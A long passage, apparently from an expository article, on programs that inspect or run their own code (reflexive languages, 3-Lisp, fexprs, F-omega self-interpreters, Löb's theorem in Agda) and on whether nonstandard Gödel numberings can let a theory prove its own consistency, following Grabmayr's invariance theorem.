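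Setting up the copy takes a fixed amount of work, however long the input. A program does this work even if its task never uses the copy, unless an optimiser removes the unused work. Jones reports that Bonfante removed it with a simple optimiser that deletes code whose results the program does not need.

### Running one's own code

In a language without recursive functions, a program can still compute the factorial n! by running its own code on n − 1 and multiplying the result by n. The recursion theorem provides such a program, which contains an interpreter for the language, called univ, and passes its own text to univ whenever n is above 0.

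Hansen, Nikolajsen and colleagues (1989), in *Experiments with Implementations of Two Theoretical Constructions*, programmed the standard proofs of Kleene's and Rogers's theorems in Mixwell, a small Lisp-like language. Mixwell programs are also Mixwell data, so the experiments needed no Gödel numbers. The team found the resulting programs, as they had expected, "far too inefficient for practical use". Neil Jones, one of the four researchers, reports in his later textbook *Computability and Complexity* (1997) that every factorial program they built by either method took more than exponential time in n.

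The cause is nested interpretation. To compute 3!, the program runs directly and passes its text to univ with the input 2. This copy does the same with the input 1, starting a second univ that the first has to interpret. Input 1 is therefore handled two interpreters deep, and input 0 three deep. If each interpreter makes the program it runs ten times slower, a step at the deepest level takes as long as 1,000 ordinary steps for 3! and ten billion for 10!.

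If each level of interpretation slows a program by a constant factor, running time grows exponentially with the number of levels, as Jones describes in his 2013 paper. The textbook's stronger wording could also be right, since some interpreters slow down further as the amount of data grows. Two agents that simulate each other also face this growth in running time if each uses an interpreter written in its own language.

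The recursion theorem itself does not cause the slowdown, because making the copy takes the same time at every level. A Python quine could compute n! by passing its text to `exec`, in time roughly proportional to n if we ignore the time spent multiplying large numbers. Every call to `exec` uses the same runtime, which recompiles the text but does not start one interpreter inside another.

### Jones's reflexive language

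Hansen and colleagues solved the problem by changing the language. Jones presents the same solution in the textbook with a small language called I, whose programs and data are both trees. His reflexive language, I↑, adds two expressions. The expression `*` evaluates to the running program's text, as a tree, and `univ(E, F)` runs the program E on the input F. To output its own text, a program only has to assign `*` to its output variable. The factorial program returns 1 if x is 0 and otherwise returns x times `univ(*, x - 1)`.

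An ordinary interpreter can handle both additions. It has to keep the program that it is executing in some variable, so when it reaches `*`, it copies the contents of that variable. For `univ(E, F)`, it does the following:

1. It evaluates E and F, which gives a program and an input.
2. It saves the current data of the calling program.
3. It adds the new program to its own list of pending commands and runs it on the input.
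4. It stores the result and restores the saved data.

The new program runs like a subroutine, on the interpreter that is already there. With this change, the factorial program took approximately linear time.

The designer still has to decide what counts as a program's own text when one program runs another. Jones describes `*` as the text of the program currently being executed, but his interpreter does not update the variable that holds this text during a `univ` call. If program A runs a different program B, `*` inside B returns the text of A. This does not affect the factorial, where A and B are the same program. An interpreter could avoid the problem by saving and replacing the text along with the data.

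The remaining overhead is one layer of interpretation, which slows every program in the language, including those that never use `*`. In 2013 Jones called the extension "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)" for a related reason, and he left open whether nested interpretation can be avoided without slowing down everything else. He suggested, among other things, an interpreter that first translates a program into the language the interpreter runs in and then jumps to the translation. This adds a fixed amount of time for each program instead of multiplying its running time. Python's `exec` comes fairly close to this design.

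### 3-Lisp and its tower of interpreters

The expression `*` provides a program's text but not its current state, such as the values of its variables and the work that remains. Brian Cantwell Smith's language 3-Lisp, from his doctoral research at MIT in the early 1980s, provides these too. Its programs run on an interpreter written in 3-Lisp, which runs on another copy of itself, and so on without end. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) numbers the levels of this tower from 0, where the user's program runs.

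A program reaches level 1 by calling a reflective procedure. When called with x + 1, a reflective procedure receives the expression itself, where an ordinary procedure would receive its value. It also receives the environment (the variables and their values) and the continuation (a function that represents the rest of the computation). It can evaluate the expression, change it, or abandon the rest of the computation and continue somewhere else.

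3-Lisp defines its own `IF` in this way, as a procedure that evaluates the condition and then only the branch it needs. Reflection still does not cover some parts of the system, including error handling, input and output, and garbage collection.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but almost all of them would process only the interpreter's own code. Des Rivières calls these levels boring. A program's degree of introspection is the lowest number such that all levels above it are boring. Ordinary programs have degree 1, and a program that runs the user's code at level 1 has degree 2.

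If a conventional implementation can run programs of degree 1, it can run a program of degree n by placing n − 1 real copies of the interpreter between itself and the program. The degree is rarely known in advance, so the implementation can start with no extra copies and restart the computation with one more whenever it detects that it needs one. This works for every program of finite degree.

It is also slow, since each extra interpreter typically slows execution by "orders of magnitude", as in the factorial experiments. A better implementation would move up a level only when the program requires it, by working out the state that the next interpreter would have been in, and move back down once the program no longer needed that level. Moving down is harder because code that a user has run at a higher level may have changed something there that takes effect only later. Des Rivières compares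 this to a time bomb that the implementation must not overlook.

Later systems reduced the overhead for programs that do not use these facilities. Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa (1996) describe a framework for reflective languages in which such programs run as fast as they would on an ordinary interpreter written in the language it interprets. This is still usually much slower than compiled code.

### Reflection and computable functions

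None of this changes which functions a general-purpose language can compute. Jones's interpreter for I↑ is itself a program in I, and a conventional implementation can run any 3-Lisp program of finite degree. For `*` alone there is a simpler argument. To remove it from a program, a programmer can replace it with a quotation of the original text:

```
print(len("print(len(*))"))
```

This program prints 13, as the original did, but it has 27 characters, so it computes the same function without giving its own length. To preserve the task of printing the program's own length, the programmer has to use the recursion theorem, and the output changes to the length of the new program.

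Languages in which every program halts are more sensitive to such additions, since they cannot contain their own interpreter. Adding `*` alone does not let such a language compute any new functions, by the quotation argument. Adding both `*` and `univ` does, because the program that evaluates `univ(*, x)` on input x runs itself forever.

Calls such as `inspect.getsource` also read a file that isn't among the program's arguments, so two runs of the same code on the same arguments can give different results if someone edits the file in between. A designer who wants an agent's behaviour to depend only on its code and arguments has to either keep the file from changing or build the source text into the program.

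## What can be proved about programs that can inspect code?

Programmers often replace one piece of code with another that does the same job, and compilers do so automatically. The replacement is safe if nothing in the rest of the program can detect it. Two program fragments are contextually equivalent if no surrounding program, or context, gives different observable results when one takes the place of the other. If programs cannot inspect code, 1 + 1 and 2 are contextually equivalent. JavaScript's `toString`, which returns a function's source text, separates them:

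```
(() => 1 + 1).toString().length
(() => 2).toString().length
```

Both functions return 2 when called, but the first line gives 11 and the second gives 7. A context can also compare the text with a fixed string, so even `1 + 1` and `1+1` are not equivalent in JavaScript.

### Quotation in the lambda calculus

The lambda calculus is convenient for studying such operators because it has very few rules. The term λx. M is the function that takes x to M. The β-rule turns (λx. M) N into M with N in place of x, and two terms are equal if β-steps in either direction connect them. Equal terms are contextually equivalent, though the converse can fail. A term is in normal form if no β-step applies to it. The calculus is confluent, which implies that two different normal forms are never equal.

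For this reason, no term Q of the calculus can turn every term into its code. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) gives an argument by Henk Barendregt. Let I be the identity function λx. x. One β-step turns I I into I, so Q (I I) and Q I must be equal. But I I and I are different terms, so their codes are different numerals. These numerals are normal forms, so they cannot be equal.

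In 1936 Kleene found a term E such that E ⌜M⌝ = M for every term M without free variables, where ⌜M⌝ is the code of M. A program in the lambda calculus can therefore run code that it receives, but it cannot recover the code of an arbitrary value. The recursion theorem doesn't need to recover code, because it builds a program's code into the program.

### Wand's theorem about fexprs

A language designer can add what the calculus lacks. Some early Lisp systems had fexprs, which are operators that receive their operands as unevaluated code. Two rules add them to the lambda calculus, where V stands for a value such as a function:

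- eval ⌜M⌝ → M
- (fexpr V) M → V ⌜M⌝

Mitchell Wand's 1998 paper *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial* proves that two terms of the extended calculus are contextually equivalent exactly when they are identical up to the names of their bound variables. Wand observes only whether a program's evaluation terminates. This is enough to distinguish all other pairs of terms, because a context can pass a fragment to a fexpr that halts if the fragment's code matches ⌜M⌝ and loops otherwise. The terms λx. x and λy. y remain equivalent because their codes also differ only in the names of bound variables. Kavvos concludes that functional languages that can define quoting internally cannot be studied semantically.

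That conclusion is too broad, because Wand's calculus treats every source expression as something a program may evaluate or read. Another calculus could mark where evaluation happens, so that "evaluate 1 + 1" equals 2 even though the unmarked expression 1 + 1 does not. A fexpr that receives the result cannot inspect the computation that produced it. The useful equations then relate marked expressions instead of plain source code.

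### Inspection only inside quotation marks

Modern Lisp dialects mostly mark the parts that a program should not evaluate. In Scheme, `(quote (+ 1 1))` gives a list of three items and `(+ 1 1)` gives 2, and no procedure that receives the 2 can recover the list. In the Usenet thread *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval*, DAY (2012) cites a 1984 remark by Albert Meyer that this arrangement seems safe. `quote` looks like an operator but acts only when Lisp parses the program, so a program cannot pass it to a procedure. John Cowan adds in the thread that Scheme's `eval` normally has no access to the running program's variables.

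This reply requires a narrower definition of context. If a context may quote the fragment, the two fragments differ again, because `(pair? (quote (+ 1 1)))` is true and `(pair? (quote 2))` is false. The fragments are equivalent only in contexts that don't quote them. This restriction seems reasonable, since nobody expects the strings "1 + 1" and "2" to be equal.

The language MetaML keeps more equations by giving up inspection. Its programs can quote code with brackets, insert it into a larger quotation with an escape operator, written ~, and run it, but they cannot examine it. Taha, in *A Sound Reduction Semantics for untyped CBN Multi-Stage Computation*, describes the resulting theory as "non-trivial" in Wand's sense, because the β-rule applies even inside the brackets. To show why inspection would spoil this, Taha considers a hypothetical operator, IsApp, that tests whether a piece of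 code is a function application:

```
IsApp ⟨(fn x => x) (fn y => y)⟩    gives true
IsApp ⟨fn y => y⟩                  gives false
```

One β-step inside the brackets turns the first line into the second and changes the answer. A designer therefore has to choose between letting programs inspect quoted code and letting compilers simplify it. Taha proves that, without inspection, the rules are confluent and applying them anywhere in a program doesn't change whether it terminates. The β-rule still needs one restriction, because moving code into an escape can leave that escape without a matching bracket. For example, the unrestricted rule would turn ⟨(fn x => ~x) ~⟨4⟩⟩ into ⟨~~⟨4⟩⟩, which has one escape too many.

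Even in a language of this kind, some ordinary reasoning needs a new justification. *Reasoning about multi-stage programs* points out that β-equations are too weak to prove that two functions are equal whenever they agree on all inputs. Removing the brackets can also change a program's meaning; for example, a quoted infinite loop is a finished value, but without the brackets it runs forever.

### A self-interpreter for a language in which every program halts

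Types can enforce the separation between code and values. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) built a self-interpreter, an interpreter written in the language it interprets, for F-omega. F-omega is a typed lambda calculus in which programs can take types as arguments and there are functions from types to types. It is strongly normalising, which means every sequence of reduction steps ends. The result contradicts the conventional wisdom that a strongly normalising language cannot have a self-interpreter because some program could then add 1 to its own output.

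Type checking blocks the diagonal argument. Érdi (2015), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, a set of slides on Brown and Palsberg's paper, translates the argument into F-omega. Let u be the interpreter and let d be λx. λy. ((u x) x). Applying d to its own code would give

d ⌜d⌝ = λy. ((u ⌜d⌝) ⌜d⌝) = λy. (d ⌜d⌝).

The normal form of d ⌜d⌝ would then have to be λy followed by itself, which is impossible for a finite term. But this is a contradiction only if d ⌜d⌝ is a legal program. In F-omega, d and ⌜d⌝ can each have a type even when d ⌜d⌝ has none.

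The result depends on what counts as a self-interpreter. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, set out the definition that Brown and Palsberg use. A quotation maps each well-typed term e to a code ⌜e⌝. If e has type τ, its code has the type Exp τ. There are three requirements:

- Every code is in normal form.
- Different terms have different codes.
- For every well-typed e, the term unquote ⌜e⌝ reduces to e.

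Codes must be in normal form, so a designer cannot use each term as its own code. Different terms must also have different codes, so a designer cannot use a term's normal form as its code, because many terms can have the same normal form. The quotation is a mapping outside the language and need not be computable.

An interpreter that meets this definition is a typed self-recogniser, because it recovers a program from its code. A self-evaluator instead maps the code of a program to the code of its result. In Érdi's example with strings, a recogniser turns "3 + 5" into 3 + 5, and an evaluator turns it into "8".

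Brown and Palsberg's simplest construction puts a variable m in front of every function the program applies. With types omitted, the code of f a is λm. (m f) a, if f and a contain no applications. No β-step can apply f to a while m is unknown. The type Exp τ is (∀ι. ι → ι) → τ, and unquote supplies the identity function for m, which restores f a.

A more elaborate version has four parameters instead of m, one for each way of building a larger term: functions, applications and their counterparts for types. A program processes code by supplying a function for each parameter. For example, it can compute the size of a term by supplying functions that add up numbers. Brown and Palsberg program four operations besides the interpreter. One converts code to continuation-passing style, in which functions pass their results to other functions instead of returning them.

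Operations that inspect code can distinguish the code of 1 + 1 from the code of 2. F-omega still loses no equations, because the codes and operations are ordinary F-omega terms and the language has no new rules. Wand's calculus does lose equations, because fexpr can produce the code of any term passed as an argument.

### Weaker and stronger definitions

Brown and Palsberg's definition is easy to satisfy. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, observes that nearly any language of halping programs has such an interpreter if it can express numbers and pairs. A term can be encoded as a pair of its Gödel number and its normal form. The number ensures that different terms have different codes, and the interpreter returns the normal form, which is equal to the original term. Bauer says that this abuses the definition and asks for a better one that captures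 the structure of Brown and Palsberg's interpreter.

The barrier returns if all codes have one type, such as the type of numbers. The function that takes n to u(n)(n) + 1 then passes the type checker, so the original argument applies to recognisers. Ding and Zhang extend the argument to an evaluator that receives source text as a number, checks its types and returns either the code of the result or an error value. They assume that F-omega can also define an operation, apply, which combines the code of e with an input x to give the code of e x and is roughly concatenation when the codes are source text.

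Suppose both operations are available, and let p be λx. λy. interp (apply x x). The normal form v of p ⌜p⌝ would have to be λy. ⌜v⌝, so v would contain its own code. Under an ordinary encoding, the numeral for a term's code is longer than the term, so no term can contain its own code.

This argument depends on the operation `apply`. Suppose the code of e is a pair of Gödel numbers, one for e and one for its normal form. An evaluator then only has to replace the first number with the second. But `apply` would have to find the normal form of e x, which is the work the evaluator avoided. Verkleij (2021), in *A Study In Meta*, likewise finds that a strongly normalising calculus can have a self-evaluator, answering a question Brown and Palsberg had left open.

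| Interpreter | Type of the codes | Output | Possible in F-omega? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed self-recogniser | Exp τ for a program of type τ | The program | Yes |
| Self-recogniser on numbers | One type for all programs | The program | No |
| Self-evaluator alone | One type for all programs | The code of the result | Yes, if codes include the result |
| Self-evaluator with apply | One type for all programs | The code of the result | No |

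*Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (Brown and Palsberg, 2017) extends F-omega to build a typed self-evaluator. The additions include recursive types, which in general allow programs to run forever.

### Intensional recursion and Löb's rule

Kavvos uses types to describe what programs can safely do with code. Write □A for the type of code for programs of type A. Three operations are available even in the untyped lambda calculus:

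- E runs code, so it has type □A → A.
- app combines ⌜M⌝ and ⌜N⌝ into ⌜M N⌝, so it has type □(A → B) → □A → □B.
- gnum turns ⌜M⌝ into ⌜⌜M⌝⌝, so it has type □A → □□A.

Read as logical formulas, these types are the axioms T, K and 4 of the modal logic S4. None of the listed operations has type A → □A, which Barendregt's impossible Q would have.

Intensional recursion is recursion in which a program has access to its own code and not only to its own results. For any f of type □A → A, it provides a program u of type A such that u = f ⌜u⌝. The proof sets W = λx. f (app x (gnum x)) and u = W ⌜W⌝. Then

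u = f (app ⌜W⌝ (gnum ⌜W⌝)) = f (app ⌜W⌝ ⌜⌜W⌝⌝) = f ⌜W ⌜W⌝⌝ = f ⌜u⌝.

Ordinary recursion is a special case. If f runs its input with E and then applies g to the result, then u = g u, so u is a fixed point of g.

At the level of types, the theorem turns a program of type □A → A into a program of type A. Löb's rule has the same form, since it infers A from a proof of □A → A. Kavvos therefore adds this rule to a typed language with boxes. The arithmetical proof of Löb's theorem also closely resembles the standard lambda term for recursion, (λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x)), in which a function receives a copy of itself instead of its code. *Löb's theorem is (almost) the Y combinator* (2016) makes this comparison.

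Kavvos's language has both Löb's rule and □A → A for every A, a combination that would make PA inconsistent. Applying Löb's rule to the evaluator E, which has type □A → A, gives a program u = E ⌜u⌝ that runs itself forever. Such a program exists for every type A, so the language is useless as a logic in which every program counts as a proof. Kavvos uses confluence to prove that the language is consistent in a different sense, namely that its equations do not make all programs equal.

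### Löb's theorem for typed syntax trees

*Löb's Theorem*, by Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein, uses Agda to define small languages that are consistent as logics but can't interpret their own programs. In these languages, □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X. One version takes Löb's theorem as a primitive, and a 12-line Agda proof shows that this adds no contradiction. Another version, about a hundred lines long, instead takes a quine for types as its primitive. For each φ, this provides a type Q that programs can convert to φ(⌜Q⌝) and back, where ⌜Q⌝ is the syntax tree of Q. Choosing "□v → X" as φ(v) makes Q the diagonal sentence in Löb's proof.

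Gross and colleagues also build the quine from an operation that adds a level of quotation, like Python's `repr`. The quine's template is a syntax tree with a gap, and the gap has to hold a syntax tree with a gap of the same kind, and so on, so the template's type would be infinite. Gödel numbers avoid this problem because they have the same type whatever formula they encode. Gross and colleagues avoid it by packing each tree together with a description of its gap. All the packages have one type, and the program checks the description when it opens a package.

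Such a language cannot have an interpreter of type □X → X for every X. If it did, Löb's theorem would turn the interpreter for the empty type into a program of that type, but the empty type has no programs. Gross and colleagues explain that their theorem does not carry over to Brown and Palsberg's representation of F-omega, because that representation has no separate syntax for types. Its unquote can therefore have the type Exp τ → τ for every τ without contradicting the theorem.

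The simple construction with m shows that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to F-omega, because F-omega lacks the diagonal sentence that Löb's proof needs. Any value a of type τ gives λm. a, which has type Exp τ but usually isn't the code of a. Exp τ and τ are therefore equivalent as propositions, and the Löb conditions hold trivially. The diagonal sentence B ↔ (□B → A) becomes B ↔ (B → A), the sentence in the paradox that Löb recorded. When A is false, no such B exists in a consistent logic. An agent that finds a value of type Exp τ in F-omega has not found a proof about provability.

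### What an agent can still prove about its own code

Suppose an agent has proved that a fast subroutine N equals its current subroutine M, and wants to install N. In F-omega, it can replace M with N everywhere and prove that the whole program computes the same thing. In a language with fexprs or JavaScript's `toString`, it also has to prove that no other part of the program inspects M in a way that affects the result. This may be impossible to prove in advance if the program loads new code later. With boxes, the agent can replace M with N outside the boxes, but it cannot infer ⌜M⌝ = ⌜N⌝ from M = N.

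An agent that can inspect code can prove equations about it, such as u = f ⌜u⌝, where u is the agent's own program and ⌜u⌝ is its code. If the agent improves itself by replacing u with an equal but faster program w, then w = f ⌜u⌝, so the new program still acts on the old code. To get a program that acts on its own code, the agent has to find a v that satisfies v = f ⌜v⌝. This v may behave differently from u unless f gives equal results for the codes of equal programs. That condition holds if f only runs the code, but not if f measures the code's length.

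## Can the choice of Gödel numbering let a theory prove its own consistency?

The choice of numbering can let a theory prove its own consistency if any rule that gives different expressions different numbers counts as a Gödel numbering. Grabmayr constructs numberings for which some formula meets all three Löb conditions, yet PA proves the consistency sentence built from that formula. No program can compute these numberings, and Gödel's second theorem holds for every numbering that is computable in a sense defined below. Whether this result preserves the usual reading of the theorem depends on whether it is fair to require computability.

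### Even codes for theorems

Assuming PA is consistent, we make two lists. The first contains every theorem of PA, and the second contains every other expression, including refutable sentences, undecided ones and meaningless strings. Counting from 0, we give entry k of the first list the code 2k and entry k of the second 2k + 1. Different expressions then have different codes, and an expression is a theorem exactly when its code is even.

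Now let Prov(x) be the formula "there is a y such that x = 2 × y". With □A as shorthand for Prov(⌜A⌝), as before, this formula satisfies the Löb conditions:

- **L1.** If PA proves A, the code of A is even. PA can check this by calculation, so it proves □A.
- **L2.** If PA proves both A and A → B, it also proves B, so the code of B is even and PA proves □B. If PA fails to prove one of the two, that sentence has an odd code, and PA proves that the code is not even. In both cases PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
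- **L3.** If PA proves A, it proves □A by L1. So □A is itself a theorem with an even code, and PA proves □□A. If PA does not prove A, it proves ¬□A. In both cases PA proves □A → □□A.

The sentence 0 = S0 is not a theorem, so it belongs on the second list. If we put it first there, its code is 1. The consistency sentence ¬□(0 = S0) then states that 1 is not even, and PA proves it.

PA also proves □A → A for every sentence A. If A is a theorem, the implication follows from A. Otherwise, PA proves that the code of A is odd, and therefore that □A is false. Under an ordinary numbering, by Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only if it already proves A.

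### The step that fails in Löb's proof

Under this numbering, PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, but Löb's argument does not turn this into a proof of ⊥. The argument fails at its first step, which uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → ⊥), or equivalently B ↔ ¬□B. Grabmayr shows that no such sentence exists. Suppose there were one. If PA proved B, the code of B would be even, so PA would prove □B and therefore ¬B, making PA inconsistent. So PA does not prove B. But then the code of B is odd, so PA proves ¬□B and therefore B, a contradiction.

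The later steps of Löb's proof are still valid, since L1 to L3 hold. The diagonal lemma fails because its proof needs a formula that represents the substitution function sub, and PA has such a formula only if a program can compute sub. Under the even-odd numbering, no program can compute sub, because sub(a, n) is even exactly when the resulting sentence is a theorem, and no program can decide that in general.

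For the same reason, no program can compute the numbering itself. A computer can produce the first list by generating proofs one after another, but it can't produce the second. If it could produce both, it could decide whether PA proves a given sentence by waiting for the sentence to appear on one of the lists, and no algorithm can decide this.

A similar construction gives an exception to Tarski's theorem, which states that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences. If the numbering assigns even codes to the true sentences and odd codes to everything else, "x is even" is such a formula.

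### Numberings that are partly computable

A theory can prove its own consistency under some numberings even if the numbering meets a mild condition such as monotonicity, which requires that no expression have a smaller code than any of its parts. Every standard numbering that Grabmayr knows of is monotonic. Grabmayr constructs a monotonic numbering under which the codes of theorems are exactly the cubes from 1,000 upwards (1,000, 1,331, 1,728 and so on). The formula "x is a cube and at least 1,000" then satisfies the Löb conditions, and PA proves that the code of ⊥ is not such a number.

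The construction assigns the numbers in order. Each of these cubes goes to the next expression on a master list if that expression is a theorem and all its parts already have codes. Otherwise the cube goes to a spare theorem from the series 0 = 0, (0 = 0) ∧ (0 = 0), and so on. The number after each cube goes to a non-theorem in the same way, with strings of strokes as spares. Each number in between goes to a part of a spare theorem if all the components of that part already have codes, and otherwise to another string of strokes. Monotonicity also excludes some harmless numberings, such as a computable one by Visser that has self-reference built in.

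Another idea is to require that a program can compute the usual operations on formulas, such as the one that takes the codes of A and B to the code of A ∧ B. Most of these operations can be computable without preventing the trick. Grabmayr gives one numbering under which a program can build terms, equations, conjunctions and universal statements from the codes of their parts, although all theorems still have even codes and everything else has odd ones. This works for the following reasons:

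- PA proves A ∧ B exactly when it proves both A and B. If their codes are m and n, the program checks whether both are even. If they are, the code of A ∧ B is 8⟨m, n⟩ + 4, and otherwise it is 12⟨m, n⟩ + 9, where ⟨m, n⟩ is a number that encodes the pair.
- PA proves "for all x, A" exactly when it proves A, on the convention that a formula with free variables is provable when its universal closure is.
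- PA proves an equation between two terms exactly when both terms reduce to the same polynomial, which a program can check.

Negation is the exception because when PA does not prove A, it may or may not prove ¬A, so the parity of A's code does not determine the parity of ¬A's code. The provable and unprovable negations therefore have to come from two separate lists, and no program can compute the code of ¬A from the code of A.

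Under a different numbering, negation is computable but conjunction is not. Theorems have codes divisible by 3, refutable sentences have codes with remainder 1 when divided by 3, and all other expressions have codes with remainder 2. Negation swaps the first two classes and maps the third to itself. If A is undecided, then ¬A is too, so both have codes with remainder 2. But A ∧ A is undecided while A ∧ ¬A is refutable, so the remainders for two sentences do not determine the remainder for their conjunction.

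For truth, quantification must be dropped. The truth values of A and B determine those of ¬A, A ∧ B and A → B, but a formula with a free variable has no truth value, and its universal closure may be true, as with x = x, or false, as with x = 0.

Grabmayr also proves that no numbering lets programs both compute all the basic operations for building terms and formulas and decide from the codes which formulas are theorems. Making only conjunction uncomputable does not avoid this limit. The statement that a polynomial equation has a solution in the natural numbers can be written using only terms, an equation, negations and quantifiers, so a program could still compute its code and decide whether PA proves it. Provided that PA proves no false statements of this kind, it proves such a statement exactly when the equation has a solution. The program would therefore decide which polynomial equations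 have solutions, which is impossible by the work of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich on Hilbert's tenth problem.

### The invariance theorem

Requiring that a program compute codes from expressions raises a difficulty. Turing machines work on strings, so a machine that outputs a number has to write the number in some notation, and the choice of notation affects which numberings count as computable. Grabmayr avoids this by stating the requirement in terms of numbers alone. Each numbering induces an operation that takes the codes of two strings to the code of the string formed by joining them. The numbering is a *computable simulation* if two conditions hold:

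- A program can decide which numbers are codes.
- A program can compute the joining operation.

Grabmayr's language has an alphabet of 12 symbols, so a program that stores their codes in a table can find the code of any expression by joining the codes of its symbols. The even-odd numbering fails the second condition because a program that could join codes could also decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

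Let T be a consistent theory that has a computably enumerable set of axioms and contains the weak arithmetic R. Grabmayr proves that, for every computable simulation and every formula that satisfies the Löb conditions for T under it, T does not prove the resulting consistency sentence. One version of the proof reduces the unusual numbering to a standard one:

1. By a theorem that Anatoly Mal'cev published in 1961, a program can translate codes between any two computable simulations. Given an old code n, it generates strings and computes their old codes until n appears, then computes the new code of that string.
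2. Since the translation is computable, some formula f(x, y) represents it in T. R is too weak to guarantee that only one x translates to a given y, so Grabmayr chooses f to pick out the least such x.
3. Let Prov be the given formula for the unusual numbering, and let Prov′(y) be "there is an x such that f(x, y) and Prov(x)". For each sentence A, T proves that Prov′ holds of A's standard code if and only if Prov holds of its unusual code.
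4. Using these equivalences, Grabmayr shows that Prov′ satisfies L1 to L3 under the standard numbering.
5. By the ordinary second theorem, T does not prove that ⊥ is unprovable in the sense of Prov′. It therefore does not prove this in the sense of Prov either.

Mal'cev's theorem is the analogue for numberings of Rogers's isomorphism theorem for acceptable programming systems. It relies on the alphabet being finite, because a program can store only finitely many symbol codes in a table.

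The result is of interest because nonstandard numberings also have genuine provability predicates. Grabmayr shows that for PA, and for many weaker and stronger theories, every computable simulation has a formula that satisfies the Löb conditions, L1 to L3, and that the theory proves of exactly the codes of its theorems. The Löb conditions alone do not make a formula a genuine provability predicate, because even x = x satisfies them, although it is true of every number.

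### Is computability a fair requirement?

Grabmayr defends this condition against the possible objection that it was chosen to save the theorem. The defence starts from the theorem's subject, which is what T can prove with its own resources. If T is to reason about expressions through their codes, it should at least be able to settle whether a given number is a code and which code results from joining two others. Theories of the kind considered here can settle all such questions about a set or a function exactly when it is computable. The condition therefore follows from a requirement on T that does not involve consistency.

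The consistency sentence "1 is not even" supports this defence. Theories too weak to formalize any reasoning about proofs also prove it, and so does every inconsistent theory, since it proves everything. The sentence is about consistency only because someone put 0 = S0 on the list of non-theorems. That person already had to know that PA does not prove 0 = S0, so the proof in PA adds nothing to this knowledge.

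One could also accept the numbering but reject the formula, arguing that "x is even" does not resemble "there is a proof of x". Grabmayr finds this reasonable but notes that it is very hard to say precisely what resemblance is required. The version of the second theorem in question applies to every formula that satisfies the Löb conditions, whatever its structure.

Others have defined admissible numberings differently. Peter Smith requires computable translations to and from one standard numbering. Grabmayr objects that this assumes the standard numbering is acceptable. Raymond Smullyan uses formal systems that operate directly on strings, and Yuri Manin requires that programs can compute the length of a string and its individual symbols. Grabmayr proves that all these definitions admit the same numberings as computable simulation, which makes it less likely that requiring computable simulation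 is an ad hoc repair.

The condition also varies with the theorem, as expected from the argument from resources. Tarski's theorem is about what the language of arithmetic can define, so Grabmayr requires only that arithmetical formulas define the set of codes and the joining operation. The even-odd numbering for theorems can meet this weaker condition if both lists are in order of length, because an arithmetical formula can define the set of theorems. Tarski's theorem therefore holds for that numbering, although Gödel's second theorem fails. There is also a sentence B that is true exactly when its code is odd, but PA cannot prove that B is equivalent to the statement that its code is odd.

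Computability may be too weak a requirement on numberings in another respect. Grabmayr describes a computable simulation in which the code of ¬A is h(n), where n is the code of A and h is a computable function that grows too fast for PA to prove that it always has a value. The second theorem holds for this numbering, but PA cannot prove that every formula has a negation. Results that quantify over all codes within the theory, such as a version of Löb's theorem with free variables, may therefore need a stricter requirement that depends on the theory.

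Michael Detlefsen argued in 1986 that to show a theory can't prove its own consistency, one must show that *every* sentence expressing its consistency is unprovable. This is known as the stability problem. Grabmayr's theorem covers the choice of numbering, but it assumes that a formula must satisfy the Löb conditions to express provability, which Detlefsen has disputed. The theorem also doesn't rule out provable consistency sentences that come from unusual descriptions of the axioms, if the resulting provability formula violates one of those conditions.

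### From numberings to notation systems

A numbering assigns numbers to expressions, but logicians disagree about what the expressions are. The conjunction of A and B may be the string (A ∧ B), the string ∧AB in Polish notation, a tree with two branches, or a set. Frank Ramsey suggested negating a formula by writing it upside down, which makes a formula identical to its double negation. *A Step Towards Absolute Versions of Metamathematical Results* (Grabmayr, 2023) extends the invariance theorem to such choices.

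Some methods of self-reference depend on the notation. Smullyan builds self-referential sentences by following an expression with its own quotation, as in the English sentence about Alice. This works in Polish notation but fails in the usual notation, which places ∧ between the two formulas it joins.

Grabmayr's framework starts with abstract expressions, which record only how a formula is built from its parts. A notation system consists of a data structure and an implementation. The data structure contains objects, such as strings or trees, and a finite number of operations that generate them all. The implementation maps each abstract expression to one of these objects. Different formulas may share a notation, as in Ramsey's system, but only if they have the same grammatical category, number of free variables and logical content.

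Each component can cause the same trouble as a deviant numbering:

- **Implementation.** Represent each theorem of PA by a string of even length and every other expression by a string of odd length. Then use an ordinary numbering of strings. "x is the code of a string of even length" satisfies the Löb conditions, and PA proves that the code of ⊥ is not such a number.
- **Data structure.** Keep the usual formulas, but generate strings from a list that alternates between true sentences and other strings, with "go to the next string" as the only operation. If each string's code is its position on the list, this operation just adds 1 to the code. The numbering is therefore computable relative to the data structure, yet the codes of true sentences are exactly the even numbers.

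Grabmayr therefore places conditions on the whole notation system. The data structure must have a computable numbering. A program must be able to decide whether two abstract expressions share a notation and to recognise variables, terms and formulas. It must also be able to compute the notation for ¬A, A ∧ B, "for all x, A" and the other constructions from the notations for their parts. The second incompleteness theorem holds for every notation system that meets these conditions and every computable numbering of its data structure.

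The 2023 paper treats Tarski's and Church's theorems in the same way. For Tarski's theorem, it is enough that arithmetical formulas can define what programs must compute for Gödel's theorem. Church's theorem states that no algorithm decides which sentences are logically valid, meaning true under every interpretation. If a notation represented valid sentences, and only valid sentences, by strings of even length, anyone could decide validity by counting symbols, but no algorithm could translate ordinary sentences into that notation. Grabmayr requires computability here as well and proves that Church's theorem holds under every notation system and numbering that meets this requirement.

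### What the theorems require of an encoding

Computability is sufficient for the second theorem but not necessary. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel looked for weaker assumptions. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, to derive the theorems for a logic whose formulas, proofs and encodings they left mostly unspecified. For each theorem, they assumed only what its proof needs.

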